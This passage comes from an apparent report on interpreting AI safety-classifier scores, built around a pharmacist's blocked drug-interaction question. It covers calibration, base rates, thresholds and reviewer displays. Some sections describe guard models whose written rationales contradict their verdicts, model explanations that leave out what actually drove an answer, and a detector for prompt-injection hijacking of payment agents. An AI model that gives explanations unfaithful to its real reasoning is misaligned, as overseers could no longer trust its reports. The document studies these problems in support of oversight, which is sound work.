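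This correction works well when the labelled examples resemble the later traffic. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. Hu fitted a temperature to each of six general-purpose models on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and they reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Temperature scaling doesn't change decisions if the detector picks the more likely verdict, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Papers on the method usually say that it leaves decisions unchanged, but this doesn't hold for a fixed threshold of 0.80. At a temperature of 3.5, an old score of 0.80 becomes 0.60, so a provider that rescales its scores has to move the threshold to 0.60 to keep the same decisions. If it leaves the threshold at 0.80, the system will stop intervening on requests that used to score between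 0.80 and about 0.992, and the pharmacist will get an answer as an unintended result of the rescaling.

Temperature scaling also can't correct a misplaced zero point like the one Villuri and colleagues found, because dividing a logit by $T$ never changes its sign. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the logit by a number and adds an offset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which the offset is zero.

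### How rare violations change the meaning of a flag

The base rate is the share of requests that break the rule. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1 percent break the rule. The detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 violating requests and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 15 percent of the 5,895 flags are correct, although the detector would look excellent on most tests.

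The general formula for the share of correct flags, which statisticians call precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, TPR is the share of violations that the detector catches and FPR is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The table applies the formula to the same detector at four base rates.

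| Base rate | Correct flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 450,000 | 2,500 | 99.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 90,000 | 4,500 | 95.2 percent |
| 1 percent | 9,000 | 4,950 | 64.5 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 900 | 4,995 | 15.3 percent |

Measurements agree with this arithmetic. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests one detector on three pools of data. In the two pools where most or all items were genuine, its average precision was 95.5 percent. In the third, where only 10.5 percent were genuine, it was 18.3 percent, close to the 17.7 percent predicted by the formula.

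Base rates can also change which detector looks best. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, cites results from real user traffic in which a few percent of inputs were harmful. Precision was 77.7 percent for a detector called Bielik Guard and 11.4 percent for a small version of Qwen3Guard. A detector that flags broadly can do well on test sets with a far higher share of harmful items, so rankings from those sets don't carry over to real traffic. Part of the gap may also come from differences in policy. Qwen3Guard covers privacy, for example, which the Polish scheme doesn't, so a flag can be right under one policy and wrong under the other.

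To publish an honest precision figure, a provider has to state the base rate behind it. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety API, reports precision at assumed base rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent, using the unfavourable ends of its error margins. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting a range because people rarely know the base rate precisely. Measuring the base rate is laborious when violations are rare. If 0.1 percent of requests are violations, reviewers would have to label 10,000 random requests to find about ten. Precision is easier to measure directly, because reviewers can label a random sample of a few hundred flags and count how many are correct.

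### What 0.83 is worth

Even if the pharmacist's detector is perfectly calibrated, the base rate on which someone calibrated it matters. Suppose half of the test items broke the rule. A score of 0.83 then means odds of 0.83 to 0.17, or 4.88 to 1. Since the test set began with even odds, a violating request was 4.88 times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. In traffic with a base rate of 0.1 percent, the starting odds are 0.001 to 0.999, so the calculation becomes

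$$\frac{0.83}{0.17} \times \frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 4.88 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0049$$

These odds correspond to a probability of roughly 0.5 percent, or about one violation in every 200 requests with this score. The next table gives the probabilities for other scores.

| Score, calibrated on a half-and-half test set | Odds on the test set | Chance of a violation at a base rate of 0.1 percent |
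|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 0.4 percent |
| 0.83 | 4.88 to 1 | 0.5 percent |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 1.9 percent |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 9.0 percent |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 50 percent |

A flag at 0.83 has a 0.5 percent chance of being correct, even though 15 percent of all flags are correct, because the average flag has a much higher score. On the half-and-half test set, 99.4 percent of this detector's flags would be correct, so if its scores are calibrated there, the flagged items must have an average score of about 0.994. Violating requests are 180 times as likely as harmless ones to be flagged (90 percent against 0.5 percent), but only 4.88 times as likely to get a score of 0.83. A provider that answers the hospital's complaint by citing the overall precision of 15 percent would make this block look about 30 times as likely to be correct as it was.

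The calculation assumes that violating and harmless requests each score in real traffic as they did in the test, and that only the base rate differs. This often fails for harmless requests, because test designers like to include harmless items that sound dangerous. If ordinary harmless requests rarely score as high as 0.83, the score is stronger evidence than the table suggests. On a hospital ward it may well be weaker evidence, since staff routinely ask dangerous-sounding questions about drugs. The 0.5 percent is therefore a rough estimate that shouldn't go into the record as a fact. But the assumption would have to be badly wrong for the everyday reading of 0.83 to be right. For the chance of a violation to reach even 50 percent, the score would have to be about 200 times stronger evidence in real traffic than in the test.

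Temperature scaling can't make this correction either, because it only divides logits, and moving from a base rate of 50 percent to 0.1 percent requires subtracting 6.9 from each one. A provider could include this offset through Platt scaling, but the pharmacist's score would then be 0.005, and the equivalent of the 0.80 threshold would be 0.004. Few providers would want to explain why they block requests at 0.004, though that number would describe the policy more accurately.

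A block can be reasonable even when the probability of a violation is low. At 0.5 percent, it is reasonable if one missed violation is at least as bad as about 200 wrongly blocked questions. Many people would accept that trade for help with a poisoning, but almost nobody would for spam. Hu compares detectors by weighting each kind of error by how bad it is and adding up the totals at different base rates. If both errors have equal weight and no more than 5 percent of content is harmful, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest total because it seldom raised false alarms, even though it missed more than half of the harmful items. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the comparison shifts towards models that miss less. Choosing 0.80 as a threshold also involves a judgement about how bad each error is, whether or not anyone recorded it.

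### Calibration of guard models

Liu and colleagues made the first broad check of guard models in 2024, testing nine models on twelve benchmarks. Newer guards have since appeared, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The lowest average ECE was 14.4 percent for checking prompts and 11.4 percent for checking responses, and several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90 percent confidence. Calibration was worse on prompts that attackers had written to get past safety measures. WildGuard classified these prompts well (92.8 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught), but its ECE was 34.9 percent. Calibration also depended on which model had written the text. One guard's ECE was 3 percent on answers from Qwen and 30 percent on answers from Solar.

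Their repair worked less well than Hu's. They chose each temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, which has about 450 prompts, and applied it to the others, because an operator often has no labelled examples of its own traffic. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4 to 14.0 percent, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4 to 14.5 percent. Hu's large improvements came from fitting and testing on the same mixture of items. The two studies suggest that a provider should fit the temperature on labelled examples from its own users, and that a calibration figure from someone else's benchmark gives a hospital little reassurance.

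More recent work shows that good calibration is possible, at least on benchmarks. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, which checks text and images and gives a score without writing anything first. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3 percent, and applying a single temperature reduced this to 1.5 percent. Na compared it with a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Of that guard's scores, 99.8 percent were at 0 or 1, possibly because the written reasoning had already determined the verdict.

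Scores like these leave an operator with almost nothing to adjust. If nearly every flagged request has a score of 1, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 releases very few of them, and the operator can't use the logged scores to tell a borderline request from a blatant one. When Na allowed the reasoning guard to flag no more than 1 percent of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of violations it catches. Na developed ResponseGuard and tested only one reasoning guard, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. However, *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found a similar effect with a different safety classifier. At the same 1 percent limit, that classifier caught 40.0 percent of violations without reasoning and 13.8 percent with it, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

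ECE can hide overconfident errors, so *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) also counts wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90 percent. A hospital that sends only borderline cases to a reviewer will never see these errors, because they are far from the threshold. The paper introduces LLaDA-Guard, a guard that hides parts of a text and measures whether it can fill the gaps better under the assumption that the text is safe or under the assumption that it is unsafe. LLaDA-Guard made few overconfident errors, while Qwen3Guard made considerably more, even though it was better at ranking texts by risk. The average ECE was 8.75 percent for LLaDA-Guard and 13.84 percent for the largest Qwen3Guard.

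An experiment by Lek and colleagues suggests where overconfident errors come from. They fed a request to several guards a little at a time and recomputed the score at each step. The conventional guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the sentence made the request harmless. A pharmacist who writes "dangerous" and "dose" in one sentence might cause a similar jump.

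LLaDA-Guard's lead in calibration is smaller than the comparison with Qwen3Guard suggests. Llama Guard 3, a model from 2024, had an average ECE of 9.51 percent in the same tests, and on one of the seven datasets its ECE was less than half of LLaDA-Guard's. The formula that turns LLaDA-Guard's comparison into a probability also assumes, as Lek and colleagues state, that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. The score therefore needs the same correction for rare violations as the pharmacist's 0.83.

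### A new detector version and an old threshold

A detector's threshold is valid only for the version it was set for. Liu and colleagues tested three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, on the single word "unsafe". The scores were 0.82, 0.17 and 0.47, from oldest to newest. A system with a threshold of 0.80 would have blocked the input under the first version and allowed it under the two later ones. A single word is an artificial test, but operators who upgrade a detector and keep the old threshold risk the same kind of change on any request.

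Newer versions also don't necessarily produce better scores. In tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an average ECE of 12.7 percent, against 9.5 percent for Llama Guard 3. With the threshold kept at 0.5, Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8 percent of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, up from 5.2 percent for Llama Guard 3. For the assistant with a million daily requests, the same proportional increase would add about 1,500 false flags a day.

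If a December rerun of the pharmacist's question gives 0.61, as in the earlier example, the new version may be no better than the old one. It could be the same detector with rescaled scores, since a temperature of 3.5 turns 0.83 into 0.61. The equivalent threshold would then be 0.60, and the system would block the question again. To interpret the 0.61, the hospital needs to know how the provider rescaled the scores and what threshold it set for the new version.

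The safest way to set a new threshold is to match the old version's results instead of reusing its number. The provider can run both versions on the same harmless requests and choose the threshold that keeps the share of false flags at, say, 0.5 percent. It should then run both on known violations, because the new version may catch more or fewer of them at that threshold. If the two versions rank requests differently, no threshold will reproduce the old decisions, so the provider also needs the list of changed decisions that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest. Questions that a ward used to ask freely could now be blocked, even though the overall rate of false flags hasn't changed.

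A threshold can go out of date when the traffic changes, even without a new version of the detector. When a hospital group joins a service, for example, the share of harmless questions about lethal doses rises overnight. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests automatic alarms for such changes on four safety classifiers. In 86.8 percent of the trials, the alarm went off when the traffic changed and stayed off on a matching stream of unchanged traffic. A provider could use such an alarm to decide when to recheck its threshold, but people would still have to label some of the new requests to set the new threshold.

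## How operators read scores, and what should accompany them

When the hospital's medication safety lead opens the pharmacist's blocked question, the screen may show a score of 0.83 beside it. People misuse such scores in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system despite contradictory information, which leads a reviewer to uphold the block because 0.83 looks high. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person ignoring it. A reviewer with this tendency reverses the block without reading the question.

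### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

The best field evidence on how operators read scores comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began showing hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The tool used hundreds of administrative records to estimate how likely the children were to be placed outside their home or to be the subject of another call. The riskiest calls were labeled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to send an investigator. The county later discovered that a software fault had made some of the tool's inputs wrong, so staff had seen incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the corrected scores with the workers' decisions.

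The workers took the tool into account. Of the calls that the corrected score would have labeled mandatory, they sent 58 percent for investigation before the tool arrived and 71 percent afterwards. But they didn't rely on the displayed score alone. Among calls shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Home visits suggest that they chose well, since more than half of the investigated calls with a score that was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated calls in that band.

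A wrongly blocked question is more like a score that is too high, and the workers were worse at spotting those errors. They clearly corrected for them only in the highest band. Even there, they investigated 57 percent of the calls mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 66 percent of all calls with that label. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since the corrected score is itself an estimate. Still, the study is better evidence that people notice missed dangers than that they notice false alarms.

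De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could correct the tool because they had heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the score existed. The tool gave them a number without any explanation. Showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have led workers to think they no longer needed to check the original records. A study of past decisions can't show which would have happened. The hospital can show its reviewer the full question and who asked it, much as the workers had the call itself. Experience of working without scores is harder to preserve, because new staff may never have it.

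### Reviewers shown an AI's confidence and reasons

More recent experiments have varied the display. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences and was right 87.7 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, and people working alone did better. These low-confidence sentences resemble the borderline interventions that an operator would most want a person to check.

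Ten groups averaging about 72 workers each used different displays to judge sentences on which the AI had low confidence. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but no verdict. When the AI was right, the second group was right 79.3 percent of the time and the unaided group 71.3 percent. When the AI was wrong, the two groups did about equally well. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence raised accuracy to 84 percent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. Showing only a verdict and a confidence figure also misled people, even though the confidence figures in this comparison never exceeded 62 percent and workers saw a warning that the verdict might be incorrect.

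A verdict alone did no significant harm, while the harm from a verdict plus a confidence figure was barely significant (p = 0.042). The difference between those two displays could easily be chance, so the confidence figure may not be to blame. The evidence for showing source material is stronger, but its benefit faded with practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and the full display made people significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. A hospital would have to test its display again once its reviewers had gained experience.

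A reviewer can't look up a stranger's intentions the way a fact-checker can look up an answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to moderation. In a simulated social media feed, 450 people in Germany had to report illegal posts and choose the provision of criminal law that each post broke. A third of them saw one highlighted suggestion with a short rationale, a third saw arguments for and against several provisions with none selected, and the rest had no AI help. Each person with AI help got one correct analysis and one with a planted mistake.

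When the AI was wrong, 46.0 percent of the people who saw a single suggestion still chose the right provision, compared with 74.0 percent of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 86.7 and 82.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both sides took longer, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204. Part of the benefit may have come simply from not highlighting an answer in advance. Jain and colleagues also tried opposing arguments and found that they neither misled nor helped people.

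The German experiment is a limited guide for a hospital. Its planted AI mistakes were about which law an illegal post broke. The AI never flagged a harmless post as illegal, which is the kind of mistake the pharmacist faces. The people who saw both sides also didn't write better reasons for their reports, so a better display probably won't by itself give the hospital useful entries in the "reviewer's reason" field.

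People don't always defer to a confident system. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment that found this. A safety flag is a kind of accusation, so a score of 0.99 might make some reviewers more sceptical when it should make them less so.

### Alerts that nobody treats as alerts

False alarms make people more likely to ignore a system. Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, and that giving them some control over it can counter this. A similar problem in hospitals is called alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear frequent false alarms respond to them slowly or not at all. If 15 percent of flags are correct, as in the earlier example of a large public assistant, a reviewer who checks 40 flags in a morning will find about six violations and 34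 harmless requests. A reviewer on a hospital ward might work for weeks without finding a violation.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its staff overlooked emails about the fault that caused the loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. In late July, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth, which still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them as they arrived.

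In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the old function turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC called the emails a potential opportunity to fix the fault before trading began, which seems fair. We can't know whether someone who read them would have acted in time, especially since the function had been out of use for nine years. An alert is more likely to be acted on in time if it goes to a named person and includes the likely consequence and the action required.

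Senior staff did look at another warning, on Knight's main risk-monitoring screen, which showed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Heavy trading made the figures late and inaccurate, and the screen didn't display the limit, so the person watching had to know it already. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a score of 0.83 without the threshold can't tell whether the score exceeds it unless they already know the threshold.

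### What to put beside the score

The threshold should therefore be added first. If the record shows a threshold of 0.80, the reviewer can see that the pharmacist's question exceeded it by only 0.03. But the same margin can represent different amounts of evidence. If the scores are calibrated, going from 0.80 to 0.83 raises the odds of a violation from 4:1 to 4.9:1, while going from 0.96 to 0.99 raises them from 24:1 to 99:1. A reviewer who treats every margin of 0.03 as a close call will misread the margins at high scores.

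The share of similar flags that reviewers upheld is more informative, because it comes from the traffic in question. Suppose reviewers at this hospital have examined 60 blocks with scores from 0.80 to 0.85 since the threshold changed on 5 September, and upheld one. That result counters the everyday reading of 0.83 better than an explanation of base rates would. With only 60 cases, though, the true share could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 9 percent. The figure can also reinforce itself, because a reviewer who sees "1 of 60 upheld" may reverse the next block without much thought, changing the display to "1 of 61". To prevent this, the hospital could have someone review a random sample without seeing the past results.

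Scores for every category show which rules are at stake. The reviewer can see from the question's self-harm score of 0.78 that slightly different wording could have triggered a second block. That score can also make the case against the pharmacist look stronger than it is. Poisoning and self-harm are separate rules, but the same words about dangerous doses may have raised both scores, so the reviewer can't assume they are independent evidence.

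Highlighting the words that raised a score would make the score easier for operators to interpret. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, a guard model that gives a verdict on a prompt and lists the words or phrases that make it unsafe. Words that sound unsafe to a reader aren't necessarily the ones that raised the score. The provider can test this by removing the highlighted passage and running the detector again. If the score falls from 0.83 to 0.41, the passage contributed to it. Even an accurate highlight has a drawback, because highlighting a word like "dangerous" draws attention away from context, such as a patient mentioned in the next sentence.

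Similar past cases give the reviewer something to compare the current case with, particularly if the earlier reviewers recorded their reasons. But software usually finds such cases by matching text, and in this example a pharmacist and a poisoner could use identical words. The display should therefore show who asked each earlier question and include at least one block that a reviewer upheld, if there is one. It should also show the relevant part of the rule. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes tools that highlight policy clauses for human moderators so that they don't have to search a complex rule set.

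### Whether a written rationale gives the real reason

A plain-English rationale is probably the most persuasive thing to put beside a score, so a wrong one can mislead operators. When a guard model writes out its reasoning first, its verdict doesn't always follow from that reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found mismatches in both directions, where a guard might describe a serious risk and then label the text safe, or describe a harmless purpose and then label it unsafe. In the pharmacist's case, the second mismatch would produce a block even though the accompanying note said she appeared to be checking a prescription.

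*BEAVER* (2025) measures how often the final answer contradicts the written reasoning in two reasoning models that answer users directly. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a request for toxic text, the answer was likely to break the rule against it in 5.8 percent of cases for one model and 3.0 percent for the other. When the reasoning contained a draft of secure code, the answer was likely to be insecure much more often, in 22 and 49 percent of cases. The test used only ten prompts per task, and neither model was a guard, but the low figures come from the task closer to content moderation.

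Wang and colleagues reduced mismatches between their guard's rationales and verdicts by training it on rationales that fitted the verdicts. Another model wrote those rationales after receiving the correct verdict, so the training may teach a guard to write convincing justifications regardless of what caused its decision. A rationale must match the verdict, but a match is only weak evidence that the rationale describes the actual cause.

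Testing what caused a verdict requires changing a possible cause and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which researchers worded prompts to bias a model's answers, and the model's explanations didn't mention the bias. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers asked a model to find security flaws in code, located a pattern in its internal numbers associated with its stated reasoning, and removed that pattern. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns instead. The stated reasoning seems to have had some influence, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.051), and most verdicts stayed the same.

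An explanation can also appear to work when its content is useless. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a guard gave an AI agent predictions about the consequences of its actions. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the agent's safety score by 3.46 points and lowered its task completion by 10.49 points. The interruption alone may have made the agent more cautious. A provider that sees fewer violations after adding rationales can't assume the rationales were accurate.

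Rationales produced on request need extra care. LR-Guard can reconstruct its reasoning when asked, and its reconstructions scored 0.83 to 0.89 for similarity to the reasoning of the model that trained it. These scores measure resemblance to another model's text, so a high score doesn't prove that the reconstruction explains LR-Guard's own verdict.

The hospital could check a rationale by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the guard writes that it blocked the question because there was no clinical context. Someone then adds "I am the ward pharmacist and both drugs are on the patient's chart" to the question and runs it again. If the score stays at 0.83, the lack of context can't have been the main reason. This takes a minute, and a reviewer would learn more from it than from rereading the rationale.

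### The pharmacist's display

The table shows a possible screen for the medication safety lead, with invented details. The first three rows appear immediately. The others appear after the reviewer makes a provisional decision, because Jain and colleagues cite research in which deciding first reduced people's over-reliance on AI advice.

| Part of the display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Question and user | "At what doses do these two drugs become dangerous together? My patient has prescriptions for both." Asked by the ward pharmacist on duty |
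| Rule | Dangerous substances policy, version 12: "Do not give dose information that would help someone poison a person." |
| Provisional decision | Uphold, reverse or unsure, with a reason |
| Score and threshold | Poisoning 0.83; blocks at 0.80 or above (0.85 until 5 September). This is not the chance of a violation |
| Other categories | Self-harm 0.78; illegal drugs 0.31; violence 0.02 |
| Past reviews | Hospital reviewers upheld 1 of 60 blocks with scores from 0.80 to 0.85 since 5 September |
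| Passage tested | Without "become dangerous together", the score is 0.41 |
| Similar cases | One reversed: a nurse checking an infusion. One upheld: an unidentified user asking about the same drugs |

The display leaves out a written rationale because the reviewer can judge this question without one. A rationale would be more useful for a long conversation or a request in an unfamiliar field, provided someone had tested it as described above.

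Even with the score hidden, the reviewer already knows that the system blocked the question, which still biases the review. The hospital could reduce this bias by mixing in some questions that the system answered, without telling reviewers which are which. It would need to log the text of a sample of answered questions, and reviewers would have more to read.

### Where a single number runs out

A display can't add information that the score doesn't measure. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a score meant to detect when hidden instructions have hijacked an AI agent. The method removes each piece of text from the agent's input in turn and measures how much the agent's proposed action depended on it. If the action depended more on outside text than on the user's request, it looks like an attack.

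Suppose a user tells an agent to send money to Alice. The agent needs her account number, which could be in the user's message or come from a banking tool, but the user has authorised the same payment either way. Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases of this kind, and in all of them the action scored as more like an attack when the missing detail came from the tool. They also tested an unauthorised version, in which the money would go to somebody else. It scored as more suspicious than the authorised payment, but on average the harmless change of source moved the score further than the change in authorisation did.

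The researchers then tried every possible threshold. The most they could catch without flagging legitimate payments was 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 18 of 48 with another. The cases were artificial and few, and the team had to reconstruct the score from a published description, so these aren't error rates for a real product. More generally, the score measures what influenced the action, while the operator needs to know who permitted it. The pharmacist's detector has a similar limitation if it measures how dangerous her words sound, because her job makes her question acceptable. Her job is listed in the hospital's staff records, and changing the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 doesn't bring that information into the decision.

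A reviewer can instead ask whether the written rule supports the decision. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) describes a way to do this developed at Reddit. An auditing model receives a post, the applicable rules and a proposed decision to remove or approve the post. It must cite a rule and check whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. It then classifies the proposed decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible.

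In a random sample of nearly 27,000 past decisions, the moderation model matched the human moderators poorly, with an F1 of 45.7 percent. Yet the auditor judged 92.3 percent of the model's decisions defensible, including about 80 percent of the cases where it had approved a post that humans removed. The usual confidence figure stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 whether or not the humans agreed with the model, so reviewing only low-confidence decisions would miss these disputes, as well as the overconfident errors described earlier.

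"Defensible" is a lenient standard, because when a rule is vague, both answering and blocking can pass. The auditor is also a language model, and it sometimes accepted decisions that cited a real rule but stretched its meaning. When 121 people rated 30 cases as a check, their ratings correlated moderately with the auditor's signal (0.66). O'Herlihy and Català applied the method only to past decisions, so they haven't yet shown that it improves live moderation.

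Their most practical result is that when rules were written in more detail, fewer decisions could be justified either way. The auditor assessed 37,286 decisions in one Reddit community using the rule titles alone, then with short descriptions added, and finally with the full text, including exceptions and examples. The share of decisions where the rules also supported the opposite outcome fell from 18.2 to 8.8 and then to 7.4 percent. For removals, adding the short descriptions reduced that share from 32.0 to 10.2 percent.

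The invented rule on the pharmacist's screen, "Would help someone poison a person", has the same weakness as a bare title. A reviewer could use it to justify a block if the user is unknown, or an answer if the reviewer trusts the clinical purpose. Adding "Identified clinical staff may receive dose limits and interaction warnings for patient care" would settle her case and many like it, while leaving the threshold at 0.80 for everyone else.

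## What AI providers tell operators when a request is blocked

A hospital can show its medication safety lead a score of 0.83 and a threshold of 0.80 only if the provider sends those numbers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents sending a score or a threshold with a blocked request, and operators get little more than a label. OpenAI does return scores from a separate moderation service, which operators use to enforce their own rules.

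### OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free service that checks text and images. The service returns an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1. The operator's software then decides whether to block anything. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence, which the service flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it didn't.

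The response doesn't include the thresholds, but an operator can narrow them down from its own log. The threshold for violence can't be higher than the lowest violence score the service has flagged. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the service flagged an image for violence at 0.35. If the report is accurate and both images went through the same version, the threshold is at most 0.35 for violence and above 0.37 for graphic violence. An operator who assumed a threshold of 0.5 in every category would have been wrong about violence.

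OpenAI suggests starting with the overall flag and using the categories and scores for logging, audit trails, routing and human review. It also advises against using a score to block automatically. One reason is that a safe answer can be flagged just for discussing something harmful. If the hospital's assistant declines to help a user overdose and gives a crisis line number, the service may flag that answer for self-harm. A monthly report that counts flags as violations would then include good answers like this one.

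A score of 0 can mean that the service did not check the input for that category. Seven of the 13 categories cover only text, and OpenAI warns that the service returns 0 for them when it receives only an image. If the pharmacist uploaded a photograph of the two prescriptions without typing anything, the 0 for "illicit" would look like a clean result. The hospital needs to store the response's `category_applied_input_types` field with the scores because it lists whether each score applies to text, images or both.

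Operators can also request moderation scores together with a generated answer. The service scores the request and the answer separately, and either result can contain an error instead of scores, so the hospital's software has to save errors too. When the answer streams, the scores arrive after the last word, so the pharmacist could read the whole answer before the hospital has any scores. The log should therefore record when the answer finished and when the scores arrived.

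The detector's version is harder to record. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that operators who rely on scores may need to recalibrate their policies. The model name in the example response is "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that can stay the same when the model changes. A hospital that set its own limit at 0.80 might therefore see more flags after an upgrade, with nothing in its log to explain them. It could check for such changes by sending the same fifty questions every week and comparing the scores.

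### What OpenAI publishes about accuracy

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026) reports accuracy for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To compute it, researchers lower the threshold step by step, plot the share of flags that are correct against the share of violations caught at each step, and measure the area under the resulting curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of violations in the test set.

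| Broad category | AUPRC on text | Narrower categories within it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent 0.826; instructions 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent 0.725 |

The 13 categories don't include poisoning. The closest matches for the pharmacist's question are probably "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts, and "self-harm instructions", which has the second-lowest AUPRC in the table. Every narrower category has a lower AUPRC than the broad one it belongs to, and rarity may be part of the reason, because precision falls with the base rate. The note doesn't give the share of violations in each category, so readers can't tell how much of a low score comes from rarity and how much from poor detection.

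The hospital would rather know how many harmless questions the detector flags at the threshold in use. AUPRC doesn't show this because it combines the results at every threshold, and the note gives neither thresholds nor false-positive rates. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the detector in September 2024, twenty months before the date on the note, and acknowledges that they don't cover more recent datasets or models. The table covers only text, although the service also checks images.

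OpenAI acknowledges in the note that the detector may treat otherwise identical sentences differently depending on which group they mention. To reduce this bias, it created training sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with either a demographic group or an object like a black blanket. Adding 69,000 invented examples raised an earlier version's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI gives no figure for the bias that remains, so an operator with users from many backgrounds would have to test for it.

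### What arrives when the provider decides

When Anthropic's detectors block a request, the operator receives a category and a short explanation. There are five named categories: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning) and "general_harms" (everything else in Anthropic's usage policy). The pharmacist's question would most likely fall under "general_harms", so the hospital would learn only that it might have broken a rule outside the other four categories.

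In Anthropic's example, a refusal in the "cyber" category comes with a one-sentence explanation that the request could enable cyber harm, which adds little to the category name. The documented response omits six items that are in the pharmacist's full record: the detector's name and version, its status, the scores, the threshold, the policy version and the authority for the threshold. Anthropic may well keep all six, but the hospital can't put them in its own log.

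OpenAI's cybersecurity checks return only an error with the code `cyber_policy`. Ordinary monitoring counts errors, so the block is easy to notice. But the code can mean either that the request looked suspicious or that OpenAI has suspended access because of earlier activity, in which case the request itself may be innocent. To tell these apart, the operator needs to know whether other requests from the same user also failed, so each log entry should include the user identifier sent to OpenAI. The identifier also affects the suspension process. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings before it suspends an individual user, but doesn't mention them for suspending a whole organisation that sends no identifiers.

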